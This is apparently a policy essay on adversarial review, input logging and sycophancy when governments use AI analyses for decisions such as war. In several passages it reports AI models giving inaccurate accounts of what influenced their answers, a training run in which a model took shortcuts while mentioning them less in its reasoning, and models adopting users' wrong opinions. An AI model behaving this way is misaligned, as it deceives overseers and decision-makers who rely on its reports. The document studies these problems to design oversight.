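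The committee did not judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Gary Hart, in a separate statement, called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to get a bleaker estimate. Pavel Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), writes that the panel's conclusions influenced US estimates of Soviet intentions. He also disputes the fear, which the panel shared, of a Soviet first strike. A rival team can therefore change an official estimate without improving it. The risk is greatest on questions about intentions, where there is too little evidence to expose a one-sided panel's errors.

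CIA director George Tenet created a standing group of contrarians, the Red Cell, the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its analysts began with terrorist threats and later covered most regions and subjects, according to Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration*. An account on the blog Isegoria describes the unit as semi-independent and says Tenet told its analysts to tell him things others didn't and make senior officials uncomfortable. The Red Cell outlasted the crisis, so later directors presumably found it useful. That doesn't show that it made their judgements more accurate, and its papers are hard to score because many explore unlikely possibilities.

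The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* made contrarian review a legal duty for U.S. intelligence agencies. Section 1017 gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to set up a process and make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis "as appropriate", which let the agencies decide which conclusions to challenge. The section also required a report to Congress on implementation, but it didn't require analysts to answer the objections or anyone to measure whether the reviews made estimates more accurate.

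Israeli military intelligence has had a devil's-advocate unit, Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for roughly "on the contrary"), since an official inquiry into the surprise attack of 1973 recommended one. Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 still surprised Israel's senior military and political decision-makers. The unit's head had warned four times in the previous three weeks that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, and had written twice to all those decision-makers, according to a Channel 12 report covered in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*.

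Sincere dissenters in Israel did no better. IDA, a US defence research institute, quotes a signals intelligence sergeant who emailed senior officers that Hamas's plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary to him. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* describes officers ignoring compelling evidence because women or low-ranking soldiers presented it. A mandate that requires only an objection would have added nothing, because people had already raised the right objection and sent it to the right readers.

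### Assigned and sincere dissent

A sincere objection is itself evidence that a conclusion is wrong, especially when it comes from a colleague who usually agrees with the analysis. An assigned objection, whether from a person or a model, doesn't provide that evidence just by being made, so readers have to judge the argument on its merits.

Researchers found benefits from assigned criticism in groups long before language models existed. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups that sought consensus with groups that used a devil's advocate and groups that debated two plans built on opposite assumptions. Both kinds of structured conflict led to better recommendations than consensus did. But the consensus groups were happier with the process and more willing to accept the result.

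Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). A sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any version of a devil's advocate they tested. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002). They found that real disagreement among the members did more than devil's advocacy to stop a group from seeking out information that supported its favourite option.

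In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) give two reasons to assign the role of devil's advocate to a language model. People may argue less persuasively for a position they don't hold, and they may worry that their colleagues will resent them for it. A model has no standing in the group to lose, and it can argue fluently for almost anything. Chiang and colleagues also expect it to present "genuine opposing viewpoints". This is doubtful, because the same model would defend the conclusion if someone changed its instructions, so its objections are no more sincere than those of a person assigned the role.

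### What AI critics do to human judgement

Chiang and colleagues had 350 people in 120 groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Each group received a prediction from an AI model that was right about 56 percent of the time on average. Some groups also had a devil's advocate built on GPT-3.5, which argued against either the AI's prediction or the group's majority view. It either posed questions once at the start or kept responding during the discussion.

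Only the version that attacked the AI's prediction and kept responding made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was probably about six percentage points, though the margin of error extended almost to zero. It came mainly on the kinds of cases the AI had been trained for, not those where it was least reliable. None of the four versions significantly reduced acceptance of the AI's wrong predictions. The advocate that argued against the majority had no clear effect on accuracy. This suggests that a reviewer should attack the AI analysis rather than the majority view among officials.

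An AI that always argues against people's choices can also keep them from benefiting when its advice is good. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 140 people on sorting news items into three categories, which people did with about 80 percent accuracy unaided. The AI either recommended an answer, set out evidence for and against each option, or criticised whatever the participant had chosen, even when its own prediction was the same. When the AI was 90 percent accurate, people did best with the plain recommendation. When it was 65 percent accurate, the critic reduced over-reliance compared with the recommendation, but people were more accurate with the balanced evidence than with the critic.

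In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested criticism that appears only when people are most likely to need it. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients, both with advice from an AI. After each of 30 problems, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower.

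In some groups, a trust rating above 8 triggered a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the next recommendation might be wrong. In those high-trust moments, over-reliance fell by 10 to 23 percent and accuracy improved. Counter-explanations helped less when people saw them every time. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop reading criticism closely when it always appears. A forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance, so some of the benefit may come from slowing people down.

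An agency can't copy this design directly. Officials don't learn the right answer a minute after each decision, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer people's trust from their behaviour. The agency would need a rough substitute, such as requiring a review when an AI analysis supports a policy the minister has already announced.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. They balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with the wrong general belief about a topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three short turns, and participants answered before and after the debate.

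Hearing both sides debated raised people's accuracy in choosing between two answers from 41 to 58 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was as likely to be wrong as right, accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent, a change that could be chance. People were still wrong 42 percent of the time after a debate, so debate does not replace checking the evidence.

In earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. These results suggest that adversarial review is most useful when a minister can't read the intercepts behind an assessment but the reviewer can.

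AI judges benefited less than people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, which could be chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. All three models are now old, but an agency still shouldn't let a model decide whether an objection succeeds until it has tested that model as a judge.

### How a mandated review would run

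Suppose an AI analysis concludes that Country A will probably attack Country B before June, and a minister may mobilise troops because of it. A rule that requires only that "a red team" review the analysis leaves the important choices open, and whoever decides them can make the review useless.

An office that neither wrote the analysis nor is responsible for the policy should choose the reviewer, from a pool it settled before the question arose. After the Team B exercise, the Senate committee recommended "broadly representative" critics and closer monitoring by whoever commissioned them. If the reviewer is an AI system, the agency should have seen it fail on different questions from the model that wrote the draft, and a person who knows the sources should direct it.

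The reviewer needs the draft, every document used to write it, and permission to search for more. With only the finished text, it can criticise the logic but can't discover that the original search missed a report about A's annual military exercise. The reviewer doesn't need to know which answer the minister would prefer.

The review should be short and specific, naming the assumption or document it disputes, explaining why, and saying what evidence would settle the matter. For example: "The analysis treats the fuel movements as preparation for an attack. Country A moved similar amounts before its exercise in each of the last three springs. Images of the field hospitals would help distinguish the two." The reviewer should also grade the objection as serious or minor, and must be free to report finding nothing serious, because readers can't learn anything from the grade if every review has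 to contain a serious objection.

The analyst who signs the assessment should answer in writing, by changing the judgement, rebutting the objection or conceding that it remains open. A named senior official outside the drafting team should then confirm that the answer addresses the objection. The official shouldn't require the two sides to agree. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three AI judges to reach consensus after a debate, the panels' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent, mostly because panels with a correct majority gave up the right answer.

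The minister should receive one page with the judgement, the most serious unresolved objection and the analyst's reply. If several officials will decide, each should record a view before they discuss it. In the human experiments, combining people's separate votes after a debate gave the highest accuracy, reaching 65 percent when confident votes counted for more. Group discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy.

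### Whether to make it compulsory

The case for requiring an adversarial review depends on four premises: a reviewer can find errors that the author missed, officials judge better after reading the objections, agencies won't conduct these reviews voluntarily when they matter most, and mandatory reviews still have value.

The first premise fails if the reviewer shares the author's errors, and different AI models often make the same errors. A model is a particularly poor reviewer of its own draft. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in November 2026 that the AI models it tested preferred their own output to better human work. A model that wrote an assessment may therefore reject an analyst's sound correction. An AI reviewer might also produce twenty objections without identifying the one that matters.

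Using a different model for the review helps, though Carro and colleagues' results suggest it helps only partly. When all three judges on a panel were the same model, a lone dissenter abandoned a right answer 26 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 18 percent of the time. When the judges were different models, the lone dissenter abandoned a right answer 19 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 26 percent of the time. The difference between the two kinds of panel could be due to chance with three judges but was clear with seven. A person who knows the sources still has to take part in the review, because a forged document can mislead every model. Under these conditions, the first premise is reasonable.

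The second premise is harder to defend, because a fluent reviewer can argue persuasively against a true conclusion. Carro and colleagues cite research in which debating models trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Even an honest reviewer will raise some serious-looking objections to correct analyses, and when most analyses are correct, these mistaken objections can outnumber the real errors the reviewer finds.

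Suppose 80 percent of AI analyses of yes/no questions are right, and an independent reviewer seriously objects to 60 percent of the wrong analyses and 20 percent of the right ones. Suppose also that a reviewer that shares many of the author's errors objects to only 25 percent of the wrong ones, while a devil's advocate, who has to object, objects to every analysis.

| | Independent reviewer | Reviewer with shared errors | Advocate who always objects |
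|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong analyses that draw a serious objection | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Right analyses that draw a serious objection | 16 of 80 | 16 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Chance the analysis is right after a serious objection | 57% | 76% | 80% |
| Chance the analysis is right without one | 89% | 81% | Never happens |

Officials who ignored the independent reviewer would be right 80 times in 100, while those who reversed every conclusion the reviewer seriously disputed would be right 76 times. They would do better to have analysts re-examine the 28 disputed conclusions. If the analysts got three quarters of those right, the total would rise to 85. The second premise therefore holds only if someone answers the objection and there is time to check it. Debate improved people's judgement in Carro and colleagues' experiments, but every claim in those experiments had an advocate on each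 side.

There is little experimental evidence on the third premise, but the history supports it. Pressure for Team B came from outside the agencies, and Colby resisted it. The 2004 act let the agencies decide when a challenge was appropriate. Officials have little reason to commission an adversarial review of a conclusion they like, and their staff have even less.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Once every analysis needs an objection, reviewers can satisfy the rule with a feeble one, analysts can rebut it with a standard paragraph, and officials can stop reading both. Srinivasan and Thomason's results with constant counter-explanations are consistent with this. Asking participants whether they approve of the reviews wouldn't reveal the problem. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a language model posted counterarguments in the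 discussions of 12 four-person groups. Satisfaction with the decisions rose from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, but the study didn't measure whether the decisions were better. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, people in the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest.

One reply is to limit the mandate, perhaps to AI analyses that support a hard-to-reverse decision, such as mobilisation or a pre-emptive strike, and that concern one-off political judgements for which the system has no tested record. If an attack may be hours away, officials could put air defences on alert first and hold the review before doing anything more drastic. For routine work, written questions may give much of the benefit. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to revise a proposal for a city website. Students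 who worked through written prompts about conflicts between the site's users and students who faced an antagonistic AI agent both reported more reconsideration than students who simply reflected on their work. The agent raised more conflicting perspectives, but the prompts need no software and very little time.

Another reply is to test the reviewers. An agency can slip analyses with known errors into the queue, along with sound ones, and measure what share of each draws a serious objection. If the two rates are close, the reviews have become a ritual, and the agency should replace the reviewers or stop holding the reviews. The agency can also use these results in place of the assumed numbers in the table.

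They are also needed because officials who hear that an analysis "survived red-teaming" may treat its conclusion as nearly certain. In the example, passing an independent review raises the chance that an analysis is right from 80 to 89 percent, while passing a review that shares the author's errors raises it only to 81 percent, but officials would hear the same phrase in both cases. If the agency has also tested the AI system for security flaws, an official may hear that the system was "red-teamed" and assume that somebody challenged this conclusion.

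An agency can reduce this danger by banning the phrase from its products and printing the best remaining objection instead. If the reviewer found nothing serious, the assessment could read: "The reviewer raised no serious objection. In tests, the same reviewer missed 8 of 20 planted errors." No experiment has yet shown how officials respond to such a note, so an agency should test it on a few before relying on it.

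Requiring an adversarial review is justified for the few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as going to war, where a few days of analysts' work is minor compared with the harm from a mistaken war. Requiring one for every AI analysis would probably do harm, because thousands of documents would carry the same reassuring label without anyone having seriously challenged them.

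## Recording inputs and sources

The input record includes a list of what the model received. Without that list, a reviewer can't discover, for example, that the model missed a report on Country A's annual exercise. The record lets other people check the analysis, either before a minister acts or years later, but it doesn't change what she reads, so it is of little use if nobody checks.

### What the record contains

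Software can capture nearly all of the fields below while the analyst works. The reasons for leaving a document out are the main exception.

| Field | What the agency stores | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact release, not just the product's name | Whether the system's test results apply to this analysis |
| Standing instructions | The full text that precedes every question | Wording that favours one answer |
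| Prompts and runs | Every question and answer with its time, including discarded ones | How often the model answered differently |
| Documents retrieved | The search terms and the passages given to the model | Whether cited passages exist and support the claim |
| Documents excluded | Search results that the software or the analyst dropped, and why | Relevant reports that never reached the model |
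| Settings | The degree of randomness, the reasoning allowed and the tools available | Whether a rerun is a fair comparison |
| Output | The model's text before anyone changed it | What the model contributed |
| Human edits | Each change, with its author and time | Whether a caveat disappeared, and who removed it |

An agency can't list every report in its files that the model didn't receive, but it can list the reports its search returned. Suppose a search returns 60 reports and the software passes the 20 highest-ranked to the model. The report on the annual exercise ranks 31st, so the model never receives it. The assessment and its citations wouldn't show the omission, but a reviewer with the list of results could find the report in minutes. If the search had missed the report, she would need the search terms and the date to try better terms on the same files.

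Some fields in the record require information from the supplier. A company that hosts a model may add its own standing instructions that customers can't see, or update the model without changing its name. An agency that wants a complete record needs a contract that requires the supplier to disclose both.

With a full record, someone can run the analysis again. The new text will rarely match the old word for word, so a reviewer should compare how often the model reaches the same conclusion. If the original analyst got "attack" in 14 of 20 runs and the reviewer gets it in 13 of 20 with the same inputs, the result is repeatable. If the reviewer gets it in only 4, something is missing from the record or the model has changed. This check requires the original version of the model, and companies often retire their models, so an agency should keep a working copy or pay for continued access.

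### What it can't establish

An input record doesn't establish that the conclusion is true. If the model relied on a forged order to mobilise, the record will still correctly show the order's date, its origin and the passage the model quoted.

A reader can't tell from a record of the inputs which one produced the conclusion. Suppose a minister mentions in her question that she expects an attack, the model receives 20 reports, and it predicts an attack. The record contains her remark and all 20 reports, but the model might have reached the same answer from the reports alone, or it might have followed her remark. The analysis counts as a second opinion only in the first case.

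Reviewers can test this by deleting the minister's remark, leaving everything else in place and running the question again several times. If the prediction disappears, her remark was influencing it. The test requires the record of inputs, because reviewers can't keep the other inputs the same without knowing what they were.

### Why the model's own account is not enough

Asking a language model what it relied on would be much easier than recording its inputs and sources. But the model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, and nothing in that process checks the explanation against whatever produced the answer.

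Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured how accurate these explanations are. They asked eleven frontier models 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, and added a user's suggested answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each model had to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none". The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but at most once in the four runs without it.

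The score averages how often a model named the suggestion when it was influential and how often the model left the suggestion out when it wasn't. A model that always wrote "none" would score 0.50, as would one that guessed. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it was not | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
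| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

An official therefore learns very little from a denial. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her opinion did or did not determine the model's answer. At the rates in the table, "none" from Claude Opus 5.5 should raise her estimate that the answer was independent of her opinion from 50 to 52 percent, and "none" from GPT-5.5 should raise it to 63 percent. The models did no better when Zhou and colleagues looked only at answers that agreed with the user, which are the ones an official most needs to know about.

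The suggestions seldom changed the models' answers. Wrong suggestions influenced the answers to at most 6 percent of trivia questions and 12 percent of questions about misconceptions. These questions had short factual answers, though, and a model has much more room to favour the user's view in a forecast about a foreign leader.

Zhou and colleagues found that training helps. They relabelled the "relied on" lines of small open models according to the removal test, then trained the models on the corrected versions. Three of them then scored about 0.8 on the same 1,708 questions. One still made a mistake in about one response in six across several kinds of supplied information. The researchers warn that users may take "none" as proof that the supplied information had no influence, and recommend that people in high-stakes settings also rerun the model without each piece of information.

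Many models write out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning is another possible source, and the agency should store it when the supplier makes it available, because it sometimes contains an admission that is missing from the final answer. One of the small models, trained to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, scored 0.74 in its reasoning and 0.50 in its answer.

But a developer can make the reasoning less informative without meaning to. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent over the run, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by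 61 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

That run didn't feed into any released model, and taking a shortcut on a training task differs from deferring to a minister. Still, an agency reading the reasoning in its files can't tell whether the supplier's training had a similar effect. An admission in the reasoning is therefore worth following up, but the lack of one is weak evidence that nothing happened.

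### What existing rules require

US intelligence agencies have had a sourcing directive since 2007. The current version, ODNI's 2015 *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206, or ICD 206), requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgement, confidence level or alternative view depends on one. The endnote must identify the source well enough for a reader to retrieve it, and should point to the most original source that has the information in usable form. Analysts also include a short description of the source's quality, covering such matters as access, motive, possible bias and the risk of deception.

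The directive also strongly encourages a summary statement about the sources as a whole. That statement should explain which sources matter most to the key judgements and which corroborate or contradict one another.

An input record goes well beyond the citations covered by ICD 206. The directive tells analysts to avoid exhaustive listings and forbids optional references that only show how widely they searched. This is sensible for a human author, who knows which reports persuaded her and whose readers don't need the rest. When a model writes the analysis, nobody knows which reports influenced it, and the reports the model did not receive may be the most important thing to check.

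The directive's retention period is also short. If an analyst cites something that may change or disappear, such as a web page or a chat transcript, the agency must keep a copy for at least a year. For assessments with a stated time horizon, it must keep the copy for the length of that horizon or five years, whichever is shorter.

ODNI issued ICS 206-01 on 2 December 2024 to govern the citation of public and commercial information, replacing a 2017 version that was not public, as Federal News Network reported. The 2017 version didn't mention AI, according to Pangea Research, which publishes guides to intelligence sourcing. The new one has rules for citing machine learning, computer vision and generative AI. According to the checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, analysts must document the tool's name, its performance figures, the origin of its training data, the model version and the relevant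 parameters.

Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* quotes the standard's example for generative AI, which names the platform and gives the whole prompt, a request for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader could try the same prompt but couldn't learn how many others the analyst had tried or what he changed afterwards.

According to Pangea Research, ICS 206-01 treats an AI tool as a source, comparing a model's training data to a human informant's access and its error rate to the informant's reliability. This comparison is useful but limited, because an informant may have seen tanks himself, while a model summarising a report about tanks only passes on the report. The standard's rule for data providers fits this case better. When a provider isn't the original source, the citation must state who created the data, where it is hosted and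 what the provider changed. An agency could apply the same rule to every model. The standard deals with public and commercial material, so it isn't clear that it already covers a model working entirely on an agency's own secret files.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act mostly leaves open what the logs must contain. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by face. Those logs must record the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

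Very little political analysis would fall under this duty. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor operates them. A trade ministry's chatbot might not qualify for the exemption, but assessments of foreign governments are not on the high-risk list, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control.

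### Three reports from one source

Suppose an AI analysis concludes that Country A has moved missiles to its border, and cites an embassy cable, an allied intelligence report and a newspaper article. Before reading these documents, the minister thought there was a 25 percent chance that the missiles had moved. Suppose also that each document is three times as likely to appear if the missiles have moved as if they haven't.

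If the reports are independent, the three factors multiply to 27. Odds of 1 to 3 become 9 to 1, and her estimate should rise to 90 percent.

Suppose someone traces the reports back. The cable quotes an official in A's transport ministry. The allied service spoke to the same man, and the newspaper relied on diplomats who had read the cable. All three reports come from one source, so the factor of three applies only once. Her estimate should rise only to 50 percent, or slightly more if the ally had some way of vetting him. On the US scale, the judgement falls from "very likely" to "roughly even chance".

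Under ICD 206, the analyst should point all three endnotes to the most original source available, which requires knowing what that source is. The input record lists the three documents and their dates, but an allied service may conceal its informant's identity even from its partners, so she may have to ask. A model can't trace the documents to a common source if none of them contains the connection.

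The shared origin also makes the removal test misleading if a reviewer removes only one document at a time. If she deletes the cable and reruns the question, the model still concludes from the other two reports that the missiles have moved. The same happens when she deletes either of the others, so she may decide that none of them mattered. The answer changes only when she removes all three. She can't try every combination, because 20 documents have more than a million, but if she knows where each report came from, she can remove those with the same origin as a group.

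### How citations affect readers

Citations are the part of the record that decision-makers see. In the most direct experiment on their effect, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with an AI's help. People relied more on the AI's answers, both right and wrong, when the answers came with an explanation, and relied less on wrong answers when they came with sources.

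In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review this and other studies and suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. They also note that nearly every study measures whether people relied on the AI, but few measure whether people became suspicious or checked anything, so the reason for the effect is partly a guess. In one study they cite, drawing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

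Citations can also raise trust in an answer they don't support. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding, Matthew Facciani and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, but they may have checked because they already doubted the answer, so this doesn't establish that checking lowered their trust.

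How often people open a source depends heavily on the setting. Participants in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues often clicked source links, but they were taking a test with hard questions. People click far less often in ordinary browsing. The Pew Research Center tracked about 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary on 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020) that readers clicked a reference about once in every 300 page views.

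Ministers have more at stake and less time than someone browsing the web. Many read on paper or listen to a briefer, so they can't click through to an intercept. They can't be relied on to check sources themselves, so somebody else should do it before the assessment reaches them.

### Whether anyone would read it

Critics of record-keeping can therefore argue that an agency would keep many logs that nobody opens. Ministers probably wouldn't open them. Longer citations wouldn't change that, because, as Pangea Research's *Show Your Work* observes, a reader with forty footnotes still can't tell which sources shaped the analysis.

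A sentence or two drawn from the record would help more. In the missile example, it could read, "All three reports come from one official in A's transport ministry. The model also had 17 other reports, and none of them mentions missiles." A minister can read that in ten seconds and learn more about the strength of the evidence than she would from the three endnotes.

The full record is for people whose job is to check the analysis. Courts offer a rough precedent for this kind of checking. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges in several countries have sanctioned lawyers who filed documents with citations invented by AI, and treated the inventions as the lawyers' failure to check rather than an excusable fault in the tool. Opposing lawyers also have a strong reason to look up the cases cited against them. No opposing lawyer reviews an intelligence assessment, so an agency has to assign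 someone to check it. A proposal published by Air University would have Air Force writers certify the accuracy of any AI-generated information in official documents and cite each generated passage. Certification gives a named person a reason to check, as long as someone occasionally tests whether the certificates are true.

Citations can impress readers who never open them. The best answer is to print fewer, and only after a person has opened each one and confirmed that it supports the sentence. Even a checked source can support a sentence without having influenced the model's conclusion, so the assessment shouldn't describe its citations as the reasons for the judgement.

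### Secrecy and candour

Classification limits who can check a record. Under ICD 206, agencies remove sourcing from anything they release to the public, and modify or remove it in versions for readers with lower clearance, so a legislator or an allied government may receive the conclusion with no way to check it. The record can also be more sensitive than the assessment, because prompts reveal what officials are worried about. A central store of prompts and source documents would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service.

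These reasons justify restricting access to the record, but not going without one. Cleared inspectors can examine it and report whether it was complete, without publishing the contents. The agency can also compute a hash of the record, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit the hash with an outside body on the day it issues the assessment. Years later, an inquiry can recompute the hash and check whether anyone has edited the record since. A matching hash doesn't show that the record was complete to begin with.

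A stronger objection is that logging may make analysts less candid. An analyst who knows that someone may read her prompts may not ask a model to make the best case for a view her superiors dislike. There is some evidence that people avoid sensitive questions when they feel watched. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the revelations about NSA surveillance in June 2013. Logging may affect intelligence analysts less, because they already work on monitored networks, while Wikipedia's readers were members of the public who hadn't agreed to monitoring. But an analyst who does mind may turn to an unlogged system, which would leave the agency worse informed than before.

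The agency should log every run automatically and restrict access to the log, rather than exempt exploratory work. If an analyst decided which runs were exploratory after she had seen the answers, she would put the inconvenient ones in that category and the record would omit them. Managers who write an analyst's performance review shouldn't be able to browse her prompts, and an auditor should open them only for an assessment that has gone to a decision-maker.

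### Routine, sampled and after-the-fact audits

Suppose an agency produces 10,000 AI analyses a year, and 2 percent of them have a serious fault that the record would expose, such as a cited document that doesn't support the claim. If a careful audit takes three hours, auditing all of them takes 30,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 18 full-time staff. The audits catch most of the 200 faulty analyses before anyone acts on them, provided the auditors don't start skimming.

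Auditing a random sample of 300 analyses takes 900 hours, about half of one person's year. The auditors should expect to find about six faulty analyses, enough to conclude that the true fault rate is probably between 1 and 4 percent. Management learns whether the system as a whole is working and whether a new model has made it worse. But the other 194 faulty analyses go through, so the audit gives almost no protection to a minister who reads one of them.

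People also behave differently when they expect an audit. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken's experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to certainty reduced missing expenditure by eight percentage points. Careless sourcing by analysts is different from theft from road projects, but the result suggests that auditing a 3 percent sample won't do much to deter carelessness.

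After-the-fact audits take the least work because they happen only when something has gone wrong. But auditors then know the outcome, which makes a missed report look more obvious than it was. They also miss analyses that were badly sourced but happened to be right. The records may also be gone by the time of the audit. The Senate committee's report on the Iraq estimate came out 21 months after the estimate, and an agency that kept records only for the minimum of one year under ICD 206, or six months under the AI Act, could have deleted them by then.

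A workable system would leave routine checks to software, which can confirm in seconds that every cited document exists, that the quoted words appear in it and that no run is missing from the sequence. Software can't assess the quality of a source, so people should audit every analysis behind a decision that is hard to reverse, plus a random sample of the rest. The agency should keep each record for several years after the outcome is known. When it investigates a failure, it should also pull the records of a few successes from the same period for comparison.

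## Decision-makers who already hold the conclusion

Suppose a minister has decided that sanctions will bring down Country A's government. She is unlikely to examine closely an AI analysis that supports her view, and her staff may have reasons to make sure she gets one. Such an analysis is evidence for her view only if it could have reached the opposite conclusion.

### How an analysis comes to agree with a leader

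Sometimes a decision-maker's question assumes the conclusion. If a minister asks "How will sanctions bring down the government?", a capable model will list ways sanctions could do it. The list answers her question, but it will read like a forecast. Giving the model mostly her own department's papers can have the same effect, even if the question is neutral.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to change its answer to match what the user seems to believe. For example, if a minister asks whether the government will fall, the model might answer "probably not", but if she adds that she is sure it will, the model might answer "probably".

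Sometimes staff ask a model the same question repeatedly and pass on the answer the decision-maker will like. This can work even with fair wording and an honest model, because answers vary randomly and a favourable one will turn up sooner or later. The staff needn't be dishonest either. An aide who gets an unwelcome answer may assume he phrased the question badly, try again, and stop when the answer looks right.

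### What a selected endorsement is worth

Suppose a model endorses a false claim in 20 percent of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that none of five runs endorses the claim is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. An aide who needs only one endorsement therefore has a 67 percent chance of getting it within five runs.

If the claim is true, five runs will almost certainly produce at least one endorsement. The Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the endorsement supports the claim, is therefore about 1 divided by 0.67, or 1.5. If the aide had done only one run and had to report the answer whatever it was, an endorsement would have had a factor of 4. The table shows how much an endorsement should change the confidence of a minister who starts out 60 percent sure.

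| Runs available to staff | At least one endorsement if the claim is false | Bayes factor | Her estimate should become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.0 | 86% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 | 69% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 | 63% |
| 20 | 99% | 1.0 | 60% |

The minister usually won't know how many times her staff ran the analysis. If she knows that they had an afternoon to work on it and wanted to please her, she should assume they ran it many times and leave her estimate roughly where it was.

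If the aide had reported all five runs, one endorsing the claim and four rejecting it, she would have had strong evidence against the claim. The Bayes factor would be 1/64, and her estimate should fall from 60 to about 2 percent.

Real runs are not fully independent. In the extreme case, where the model endorses the same fifth of false claims on every run and rejects the rest, five identical runs produce a false endorsement only 20 percent of the time. The true figure will usually lie between 20 percent and the 67 percent expected from independent runs, and four rejections will be weaker evidence against the claim than the calculation suggests. But staff who reword the question or swap documents between runs give the model new chances to endorse the claim.

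### How readily current models agree

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions, adding a right or wrong user opinion in 21 wordings. Every model was more accurate when the opinion was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Larger models adopted wrong opinions less often, but were no better at correcting their own errors.

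The most damaging wording presented the wrong opinion as one that the user and the model shared, and cut average accuracy from 57 to 28 percent. Some of that drop may not be sycophancy, because the prompt ended by asking what "we" think the answer is, and a model could take that as a request to repeat the group's view. Staff who write "we assess" out of habit could still cause the same drop. The next most damaging wording attributed the opinion to an unnamed expert and lowered average accuracy by 16 points.

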